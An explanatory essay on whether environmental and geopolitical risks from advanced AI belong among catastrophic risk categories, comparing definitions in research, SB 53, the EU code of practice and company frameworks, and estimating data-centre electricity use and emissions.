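# Environmental and geopolitical risks from advanced AI as catastrophic categories: how they are defined and why they are hard to model

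## Catastrophes, hazards and risk models

Researchers and lawmakers have listed several ways that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Most lists include misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight in ways people cannot reverse. Some add environmental risk, the risk that building, running or using AI damages the climate or the living world, and geopolitical risk, the risk that AI, or the race to develop it, leads to conflict between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes all four and splits misuse and loss of control into two categories each, for a total of six.

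A biological attack, a warming climate and a war between great powers can therefore appear on the same list. But researchers have built numerical models, which estimate quantities such as expected damage per year, mainly for risks like the biological attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that followed a workshop with 22 experts, covers only cyberattacks, parts of loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The two leading methods it compares both use AI-enabled cyberattacks as their worked example. Researchers may still have modelled risks outside the review's scope.

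### How large a catastrophe is

These risks are hard to model partly because there is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic". Chin uses the word for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Chin sets no numerical threshold for the disruption, so an event that killed few people could still qualify if enough of the international order broke down.

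For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge how much harm various AI risks would do. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. Their scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and describes each level in ten areas of harm. The catastrophic level starts at more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or environmental devastation on the scale of a continent. War is not one of the ten areas, so it would count only through the deaths and infrastructure damage it caused.

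California sets a far lower bar in SB 53, a law of September 2025 that applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if such a model could materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident that follows one of a few listed routes. Short summaries tend to omit part of this definition. For example, Jackson and colleagues give the first threshold as more than 50 deaths, although 51 serious injuries and no deaths would also meet it.

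Four invented events show how far the definitions come apart. In each, the AI model is large enough to fall under the California law.

| Event | Chin | Saeri and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acting without supervision cuts off hospitals in one cyberattack, and 60 patients die | No | No: 1 to 99 deaths is the middle level of five | Yes |
| A similar attack kills nobody but destroys $50 billion of property | Only if it severely disrupts the world order | Unclear: the sum falls between two levels | Yes |
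| Terrorists with expert-level help from a model release a pathogen that kills 1.2 million people | Doubtful on deaths alone | Yes | Yes |
| A war that grows out of a race for AI kills 5 million people | Yes | Yes | No: such a race is not a listed route |

The war is the deadliest of the four and the only one the California law does not cover. The law would also not cover deaths from a warming climate, however many there were, because no single incident causes them.

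The figures' different uses help explain the gap between them. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them, and the largest developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Such duties would be of little use if they applied only from a million deaths upward. Chin is classifying the worst outcomes AI might cause, and a threshold of 50 casualties would include many industrial accidents.

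Even so, the exact thresholds are choices, and the people who set them have changed them. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial floor for the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They kept the ceiling of the level below at $10 billion, so the $50 billion loss in the table falls between the two levels.

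The thresholds also imply inconsistent ratios of money to lives. California pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per person, while the Delphi scale pairs $100 billion with 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per person. Nobody meant these ratios as prices, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries at one level may not match. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. So any comparison of a financial crash, a ruined ecosystem and a war depends partly on which measure of harm the analyst uses.

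Chin treats existential risks as the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be another, even if it killed few people. The war in the table would be catastrophic but not existential, since humanity has survived deadlier ones. The top level of the Delphi survey's scale covers both "more than 1 million deaths" and a threat to humanity's existence, so a probability for that level is not a probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues contrast their threshold with the 800 million deaths that Karger and colleagues used in a forecasting tournament. That is about a tenth of everyone alive, still well short of extinction. Two published probabilities of "AI catastrophe" may differ simply because one group used a death threshold 800 times as high.

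### Hazard, event and consequence

Risk analysts describe how harm comes about in terms of hazards, events and consequences. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the water behind a dam. The water irrigates fields and drives turbines, and it hurts nobody while it stays where it is. An event is a change of circumstances, such as a breach in the dam wall. A consequence is the event's effect on things people care about. In this example, the breach drowns people, ruins houses and leaves a valley without power.

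A risk pathway is the whole sequence of steps from the hazard to the harm. In a dam failure, for example, days of heavy rain fill the reservoir, and a spillway gate that should let the excess out jams. Water runs over the top and erodes the wall until it gives way, and the flood reaches a town before anyone has warned the residents. Analysts write the steps out largely because something could have stopped the sequence at almost every one, such as a working gate, a sounder wall or a siren.

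Chin applies the same terms to AI. In a CBRN attack, the hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The argument for treating the model as the hazard, rather than the pathogen or the terrorist, is that its capabilities, like the water, have good uses as well as bad. A model that could help an attacker can also help with medical research. This choice also fits current practice, because AI companies already test their models for dangerous capabilities. Chin admits, however, that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly a matter of judgement.

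A capability test measures only the hazard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is an input to a risk model, not its result. Estimating the risk also requires other information, including who would want to misuse the model and how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

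Computer security specialists use the term "threat modelling", but a threat implies someone who intends harm. Chin prefers "risk modelling" because some AI risks involve no clear adversary. A dam can fail or the climate can warm without anyone intending it.

### From a pathway to a number

Describing a pathway to harm in words is useful even before anyone has estimated anything. Jackson and colleagues point out that doing so forces analysts to state their assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence. Chin deliberately stops there, using flowcharts to show how each harm could unfold without trying to quantify the risk. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling needs both scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. In their view, estimates alone give no full picture of the risk, and scenarios alone cannot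 support a real decision about trade-offs.

Risk estimates can be qualitative or semi-quantitative as well as probabilistic. A qualitative estimate for the dam might be "unlikely, but severe". A semi-quantitative one turns such judgements into scores, say 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact. The British government's National Risk Register does roughly this when it plots pandemics, cyberattacks and other dangers on one grid. The scores rank dangers, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2.

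A quantitative model gives each step a probability and each outcome a size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood large enough to fill the reservoir comes once in 100 years, the gate jams in 1 such flood out of 20, the overflow then breaks the wall half the time, and the warning fails in 1 breach out of 5. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that the water hits an unwarned town, killing, say, 300 people. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the storm that fills the reservoir also cuts the power to the gate, how often the gate jams in dry weather is the wrong number to use.

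The approach comes from nuclear engineering. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. They used event trees, which map the possible outcomes of an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

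Regulators and developers have practical reasons to want numerical risk estimates for AI like those used for dams, one of which is that they make risks easier to compare. If a dam has an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of failing each year, an official can rank its risk against that of another dam or a chemical plant, and weigh the danger against the benefits of keeping the dam open. Officials can't do this with words such as "unlikely", because two engineers may mean very different things by them.

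Quantifying risk also makes it possible to set a limit and check whether anyone has exceeded it. Touzet and colleagues outline a scheme in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and a regulator compares the results with a level of risk that society has decided in advance to tolerate. Existing limits for AI are largely defined by capabilities and qualitative phrases. Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift", a marked increase in what an attacker could do with the model's help, and observe that nobody can enforce the phrase consistently unless it is defined by a number.

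A risk model can also help in choosing safeguards. If better maintenance cut the gate's failures from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, the danger to the town would fall by a factor of five. A second siren that cut failed warnings from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10 would only halve it. If the two cost about the same and the owner can afford only one, maintenance is the better choice. In a model of AI risk, the corresponding question is which step AI makes most dangerous, because a safeguard there may do the most good.

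According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all call for developers to assess severe risks but largely leave open how. The European code of practice that accompanies the AI Act goes furthest. It calls for both risk modelling and risk estimation by "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define those methods. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on what they are either.

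Touzet and colleagues argue for numerical estimates even when uncertainty is large, because analysts can give them a margin of error and test them against new incidents and experiments. They do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when the figures look precise. The 1 in 20 figure for the dam's gate might come from decades of maintenance records. Few such records exist for advanced AI, so analysts often have to rely on expert judgement. Multiplying four expert guesses produces a figure that looks as precise as one calculated from four measured rates.

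## How environmental and geopolitical risk are defined

Analysts can't estimate a risk until someone has defined it, and environmental and geopolitical risk from advanced AI have no settled definitions. Many lists of catastrophic AI risks leave out one or both, and the lists that include them differ in what the terms cover. Chin treats each as a separate category and states its hazard, event and consequence, so the scheme is a good starting point. But several of its entries are hard to defend, and their faults are relevant to whether the two categories belong on a list of catastrophic risks.

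### Six risks and seven dimensions

Chin's six risks are CBRN attacks, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. In a sudden loss of control, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes over. In a gradual one, smaller disruptions accumulate, for example as AI replaces workers across the economy, until society is too fragile to absorb a shock. Chin describes all six along seven dimensions:

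- Intent: whether somebody means to cause the harm or it comes about by accident.
- Competency: whether a model succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether humans, AI systems or a combination of the two cause the harm.
- Polarity: whether a single agent causes the harm, or several agents interact so that nobody can trace it back to one of them.
- Linearity: whether causes lead to effects step by step, or through feedback loops and cascades.
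- Reach: whether the harm falls mainly on people involved in the activity ("internalized") or also on outsiders ("externalized").
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect, or follows from an earlier effect.

Reach, linearity and order are easy to confuse. A factory that poisons a river harms outsiders, but directly and roughly in proportion to what it discharges. In a tightly run supply chain, one late shipment can shut plants on other continents because each delay causes more delays, so the path is non-linear. Chin's example of a second-order effect is political unrest after automation has caused mass unemployment, which is the first-order effect.

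Chin attaches safeguards to particular values in a risk's profile, so that someone who knows the profile can look up measures that might reduce the risk. For an intentional risk, a developer might check who its customers are and protect its models against theft. For a non-linear risk, Chin suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has failed.

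Chin's summary table gives the profiles below. "Variable" marks a dimension with no specific bearing on the risk.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
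| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First-order |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second-order |

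Environmental and geopolitical risk have the same entry in five of the table's seven columns, and three of those shared entries are "variable". The two differ from the other four risks mostly in the harm to outsiders.

### Environmental risk as a by-product of computing

Chin defines environmental risk in terms of electricity use. The computing needed to train large models uses a great deal of power, and power stations that burn coal or gas to supply it emit carbon dioxide. The hazard is the energy-intensive data centre, the event is a growing use of carbon-intensive power, and the consequence is environmental harm. To link this harm to catastrophe, Chin relies on experts who believe that a drastic rise in emissions could speed up climate change, which may itself be a catastrophic risk. Chin's scheme does not address whether AI could add enough carbon to matter on that scale.

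This hazard does not depend on what a model can do. A data centre emits as much in a month of training a mediocre model as in a month of training a brilliant one, if it uses the same amount of electricity from the same source. Chin acknowledges that the damage builds up over time and that no single event triggers it, so the "event" in this category is a continuous process. In the earlier dam example, the equivalent would be a slow seep that turns the valley into a marsh without the wall breaking.

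The safeguards are different too. Chin suggests making training and data centres more efficient, supplying clean energy, and removing carbon from the air, none of which involves changing how a model behaves.

Chin applies the label "environmental risk" to emissions, but it could also cover the mining of metals for chips, pollution from industries that AI helps to expand, or an AI system that mismanages a chemical plant and poisons a river. Unlike harm from emissions, the chemical plant accident would result from a model failing at its task and would happen on a particular day, and testing the model beforehand might have given some warning. Chin's remark that the hazard has no tie to capabilities is therefore true of emissions, but not of every way AI might damage the environment.

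Chin offers the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a historical parallel. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, and researchers believe this has raised rates of skin cancer around the world. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals, and it took effect in 1989.

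The parallel fits the kind of harm involved, since the refrigerators did what their owners wanted while harming people who had no part in making or buying them. AI's share of the blame is harder to compare. CFCs and a few related chemicals did most of the damage to the ozone layer, so a treaty about them could largely solve the problem, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy. Chin reports that the 200 leading digital companies account for 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, and AI is responsible for only part of that. Governments also acted in time to limit the ozone damage, so the case is better evidence that a useful product can have a worldwide side effect than that such side effects end in catastrophe.

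### Geopolitical risk as a by-product of the race

In Chin's geopolitical pathway, governments regard AI as a source of power and race to develop it before their rivals do. The race increases tension between them, which leads to war. Chin identifies the hazard as a destabilized geopolitical environment and the consequence as international conflict and wars, but does not specify the event, writing only "could be triggered by any event".

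Chin concedes that the terms fit this category less well. Hazards in the other categories can have good uses, whereas nobody wants an unstable world. This hazard also results from most of the pathway, since the race and the tension come before it. The phrase "any event" covers every case, so an analyst cannot use it to decide what to watch for or count. Chin leaves it this open because small, unexpected triggers can escalate quickly, which is a reasonable view of how wars start. The safeguards therefore lie mostly in diplomacy and, as Chin accepts, have less to do with how developers build and release AI.

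Chin restricts the category to second-order effects, meaning instability that results from the race to develop AI, so wars that begin with the use of AI fall under other categories. Chin mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a risk similar to cyber offence, and lists "increased international conflicts" among the possible consequences of a cyberattack. A war between two states would therefore count as geopolitical risk if one attacked because it feared losing the race, but as cyber offence if the war followed an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. Chin allows for mixtures, such as a race that ends with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The broader definition in the previous section also counts conflicts that AI itself causes, so it would put all these wars in one category. That is more useful to anyone whose main concern is the war,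 because how it started would make no difference to the victims.

Chin draws a parallel with the Cold War, a contest of ideologies in which the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. In Chin's account, that contest made wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense, though those wars also had complex local causes. Chin thinks the race for AI may now play the role that ideology did then. One piece of evidence is a statement by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

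Historians still cannot say exactly how many of the deaths in Vietnam were due to the rivalry between the superpowers. The same difficulty would arise with AI, and it may be worse, because the United States and China were rivals over trade and territory long before either government paid much attention to language models. The Cold War's nuclear arms race is arguably a closer comparison to AI than its ideological contest, because it was also a race for a technology. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco, makes this comparison, arguing that neither superpower wanted the danger the arms race created, yet each had good reason to continue.

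### Where the classification breaks down

Chin included three of the six risks (CBRN attacks, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) because AI companies typically test their models for the relevant capabilities. Chin included the other three because each has a distinct combination of dimensions and because people increasingly regard them as credible catastrophic threats. Chin did not choose the risks for their size and gives no estimate to support that view of the other three, so the inclusion of environmental risk is not evidence that AI could cause an environmental catastrophe. Chin may have included it largely to illustrate the scheme's dimension for harm to outsiders.

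If these categories are included because their risk profiles are distinct, the profiles have to be accurate, and some entries look wrong. Chin calls environmental risk linear, which fits the first part of the pathway, since a data centre that draws twice as much electricity from the same grid emits about twice as much carbon. But the resulting warming can cause further warming. It melts ice, exposing darker land and water that absorb more heat, and it thaws frozen soils, which then release more greenhouse gases. Under Chin's own definition, such feedback loops are among the things that make a pathway non-linear. The mistake matters in practice because Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and other methods for non-linear ones.

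Chin also calls geopolitical risk unintentional. This is probably right for most wars that grow out of a rivalry, since the people who fund AI laboratories are not trying to start a war. But governments enter the race on purpose, and a state that attacks before its rival gets too far ahead does so intentionally. Chin's suggested measures for unintentional risks are better accountability and analysis of what caused past AI failures, neither of which would do much to stop a government that had chosen to fight.

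The entries for reach are the least convincing. Chin defines internalized harm as harm that stays mainly with the people or organisations directly involved in the activity, and classifies CBRN attacks and both kinds of loss of control this way. But almost everyone who died in an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with the attacker or the model. Chin's scenario for sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, which would also harm far more people than those directly involved. Perhaps Chin counts the victims of an attack as involved because the attacker targets them, but a contagious disease soon spreads to people who weren't targeted.

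Chin's entries for gradual loss of control contain a smaller inconsistency. Chin lists both its competency and its order as "variable" in the text, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table.

Together these problems remove most of the differences between three of the categories. If environmental risk is non-linear and all six risks can harm outsiders, then environmental and geopolitical risk differ only in order. Gradual loss of control, as Chin's text describes it, differs from both only in polarity and order, and those entries do not conflict because one of the two being compared is always "variable". Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that others might be useful. The scheme helps by showing that some proposed AI catastrophes do not begin with a dangerous model, which is easy to forget when reading the tests that AI companies publish.

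### Other researchers' lists

Researchers who write about rivalry between states mostly agree that it is dangerous, but they classify it differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a Delphi survey of 272 experts, takes its 24 risks from an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Repository. One of them, "competitive dynamics", covers developers and states that release unsafe systems in their hurry to get ahead. It does not include war, so its place among the experts' five most severe risks is not a forecast of war. War fits better under another of the 24 risks, the use of AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, where it would count as a form of misuse.

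CAIS puts rushed AI development and war in a single category, "AI race", one of four alongside malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The category covers companies cutting corners on safety, workers losing their jobs to AI, autonomous weapons, and "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict very quickly. This keeps everything that competition causes in one place, but a single judgement about the "AI race" could refer to a faulty chatbot or to a nuclear exchange.

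*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, treats rivalry as something that contributes to other risks, not as a risk in itself. It lists corporate and geopolitical pressure among the conditions under which people develop AI, alongside weak safety cultures and too little spending on safety research. It still counts war among the possible catastrophes, with the example of an accidental exchange of weapons caused by AI in military command systems.

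Environmental risk appears in fewer places. It is one of the 24 risks in the MIT survey, where one expert explained it much as Chin does, predicting that data infrastructure and large models would keep consuming energy and straining resources. Neither CAIS nor CNAS has an environmental category. CAIS does mention CFCs, but draws the different lesson that people may take years to discover the dangers of a new technology, which is an argument for releasing AI slowly.

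Some lists of AI risks are so general that either environmental or geopolitical risk might fit. According to Chin, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last category is very broad.

### Laws, codes and company frameworks

Lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophic AI risk by what a model does. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, lists three routes to catastrophe: a model might give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A data centre's emissions and a war over the race for AI both fall outside this list. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the definition would not cover a lawful American military operation that used a frontier model, even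 if the model behaved in one of the listed ways. The law's opening findings list climate science and wildfire prevention among the fields that AI could help.

These omissions may last. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition in the amended RAISE Act, its own law on frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act borrows California's thresholds and its categories of model conduct. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

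The European Union's approach is broader. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, published on a Future of Life Institute website. Under the code's safety chapter, companies must always assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up their own list, starting from broad types such as risks to public health, public security and society as a whole. The examples for this list include risks to the environment and animal welfare, but not war or international security.

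A risk on the company's own list has to pass three further tests: it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU's market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Emissions from data centres would probably fail the first test, because they depend on how much computing people do, not on how capable the models are. An older model that answers billions of questions a day may use more power than a more capable new one with few users. An AI system that could damage an ecosystem by running industrial equipment is more likely to pass, since the code includes the ability to control physical systems among its sources of risk. There is also a reasonable case that war passes the first test, because governments are competing for the most advanced capabilities. The code names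 the environment but not war, even though war may fit its criteria better than emissions, the main environmental pathway.

The code also requires companies to report serious harm to the environment within 15 days of learning that their model led to it, directly or indirectly. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. A company could report a chemical spill under this rule, but a contribution to global warming would be hard to report because the report has to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation of them.

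The choice of the four specified risks was contentious. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk and that early drafts also covered infringements of fundamental rights. Civil-society groups protested against the third draft in a letter on the website of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025). They argued that the draft departed from an international scientific report that treated several harms from general-purpose AI as already well established. The letter concerned rights rather than the climate, but it shows that disagreements about which harms should count could change the list.

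Chinese officials and experts published the first version of their own framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls that version a governance "toolbox" without the force of law. According to Chin's summary, it separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications, and divides the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Neither the environment nor war has its own heading, though "real-world" risks could include both. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that version 2.0 reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

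AI companies have kept to the narrowest list of risks. Chin describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as based on tests of certain capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as the areas of consensus. The European code may push companies to consider more risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the code's procedure. An example framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, begins with the code's broad types of risk, including risks to non-human welfare. A company that followed this example would at least have to consider such harms before excluding them.

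| List | Environmental risk | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | Included, as a cost to outsiders | Included, as a second-order effect of the race for AI |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Included, as one of 24 risks | Only as a race that leads to unsafe releases |
| CAIS | No category | Included under "AI race", together with corporate haste |
| CNAS | No category | A condition that makes other risks worse |
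| EU code of practice | An example to consider, but not one of the four specified risks | Not named |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Outside the definition unless one of the listed kinds of model conduct causes the harm | Outside the definition on the same ground |
| Frontier Model Forum's areas of consensus | Not included, because the areas concern dangerous capabilities | Not included, for the same reason |

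### Whether they belong on the list

There is a good case for leaving both categories out of rules for developers. A company can test whether its model usefully helps someone make a pathogen, and withhold the model if it crosses a threshold set in advance. But no test of a model will show how much coal the local grid will burn in 2030, or how a foreign government will react to the model's release. If a law required developers to assess the risk of war before every release, they would probably write a lot of boilerplate.

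Governments already have energy regulators, environmental agencies and climate negotiators to deal with emissions, and foreign ministries and armed forces to deal with war. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a steelworks, so there is no climate reason to give AI its own rules, and a carbon tax would cover both.

Treating rivalry as a separate risk can also lead to double counting. If a company skips its safety tests because a foreign competitor is catching up, and terrorists then use its model to make a weapon, the deaths belong under misuse. An analyst who also counts them under geopolitical risk, because the race caused them, overstates the total. This is a reason to prefer CNAS's approach, which treats rivalry as a factor that raises the probability of other risks rather than as a separate risk.

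A list of AI risks that included only misuse and loss of control would leave out some wars, however many people they killed. For example, a state might attack its rival because it fears that the rival will soon have a decisive lead in AI. In that case, nobody has misused a model and no model has escaped control. The attack could come before the feared system even exists. A separate geopolitical category is therefore worth having, as long as analysts use it only for conflicts that the other categories don't cover.

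The argument from capabilities is also weaker for war than for emissions. Governments race because of what they expect advanced models to do for their economies and armed forces, so capabilities start the pathway to war even though no benchmark can measure the outcome. The argument holds for emissions, but it shows only that model tests are the wrong tool. Developers still decide how efficiently to train their models and have some say over where the electricity comes from. Chin accepts that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, often the developer, should do so, but considers this insufficient and calls for risk management by governments and society as well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly doubts that guardrails on models can do much about competition between companies or countries.

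A list of a product's own dangers can miss the greatest harm it causes. A careful refrigerator manufacturer in 1970 might have listed fires, electric shocks and leaks. Damage to the ozone layer, the greatest harm, would not have been on the list, because it happened in the stratosphere and affected people who might never have owned a refrigerator. It took a treaty to deal with it. Environmental agencies can take over such a problem once someone has identified it, but they may be slow to notice a new source of harm if everyone who studies the technology has decided that the subject is someone else's responsibility.

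Whether to include the two categories depends on who will use the list. SB 53 sets duties for developers, so it has good reason to cover only what a developer can test and control. A government that wants to know which catastrophes AI might help cause has much less reason to stop there. But the two categories may not be equally well founded. AI capabilities could plausibly lead to a war that would be catastrophic by almost any standard, though it is unclear how much more likely AI makes such a war. Climate change is also large enough to qualify, but its causes are spread across the whole economy, so the case for listing it as an AI risk depends on how much of the warming AI could cause.

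## Emissions from the computing that AI uses

The argument that AI could directly cause a climate catastrophe, through the electricity it uses, has four premises:

1. AI raises the demand for computing.
2. More computing uses more electricity.
3. Generating that electricity emits carbon dioxide.
4. The carbon dioxide warms the planet enough to cause a catastrophe.

Chin's environmental pathway follows roughly these steps but gives no figures for them. The first three premises are true, so whether the argument holds depends on the quantities. Energy agencies and climate scientists have published enough data to do the whole calculation.

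### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI* estimates that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, after five years of growth at 12% a year. The IEA's update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that use rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand.

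These totals include email, video streaming and company databases as well as AI. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), shows consumption by data centres built for AI tripling between 2025 and 2030, while consumption by conventional ones rises by 40%. With the total rising from 485 to 950 TWh, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total, and will use slightly more than half in 2030. The split is rough, because some AI runs in conventional data centres and AI-focused ones can do other work.

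AI has become more energy-efficient very quickly, but its total electricity use has not fallen. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and they used it for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating a video or running an agent (a system that carries out a long task by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

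Most of this energy now goes into running models (inference) rather than training them, which is where Chin's account of the pathway starts. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a peer reviewer of the IEA's 2025 report on AI, quotes the agency's finding that the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference". A ban on training new models would therefore leave most of the current energy use in place.

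### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity demand before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade, which did not happen. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that data centres' electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, although their computing output grew more than sixfold. Servers became more efficient, and companies moved their work out of small, wasteful server rooms into very large data centres. A projection that assumed electricity use would grow in proportion to computing would have been about six times too high.

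The IEA's recent forecasts have been more accurate so far. The 17% growth in 2025 matched its projection, and its figure for 2030 has changed only slightly, from 945 to 950 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in* reports only one significant revision, a cut to the near-term path of the high-growth scenario because equipment shortages are delaying construction. However, one accurate year is weak evidence about 2030, and forecasts could again prove too high, as in the 2010s, if efficiency gains start to outpace demand.

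The IEA's 2025 scenarios are further apart for 2035. Consumption levels off at around 700 TWh if people adopt AI more slowly than expected and local bottlenecks persist, and it passes 1,700 TWh if they adopt it rapidly. The central case is about 1,200 TWh. The IEA's 2026 update adds that demand after 2030 could be even higher once manufacturers catch up with orders for chips and electrical equipment.

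The emissions forecast has changed more than the electricity forecast. In 2025 the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* forecast that data centres' emissions would peak at about 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030 and fall to about 300 million by 2035. The 2026 update forecasts about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

### What powers the data centres

Coal supplies about 30% of data centres' electricity, renewables 27%, natural gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. The IEA bases these shares on the power stations that physically supply the data centres. Companies often report a cleaner mix because they count renewable power they have paid for elsewhere on the grid. The mix varies widely by country. Coal supplies nearly 70% in China, while gas is the largest source in the United States, at over 40%.

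The electricity that meets new demand will be somewhat cleaner. The IEA expects renewables to meet nearly half of the growth in demand to 2030, and coal and gas together to meet over 40%. In the United States, though, gas adds more than renewables, about 130 TWh a year by 2030 compared with 110 TWh.

Some American developers are building their own gas plants because a grid connection would take years. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts (GW) of such projects, but satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030. If 27 GW ran day and night and emitted half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is a high estimate, the plants would add about 0.12 billion tonnes a year. That is more than half of what all data centres emitted in 2025.

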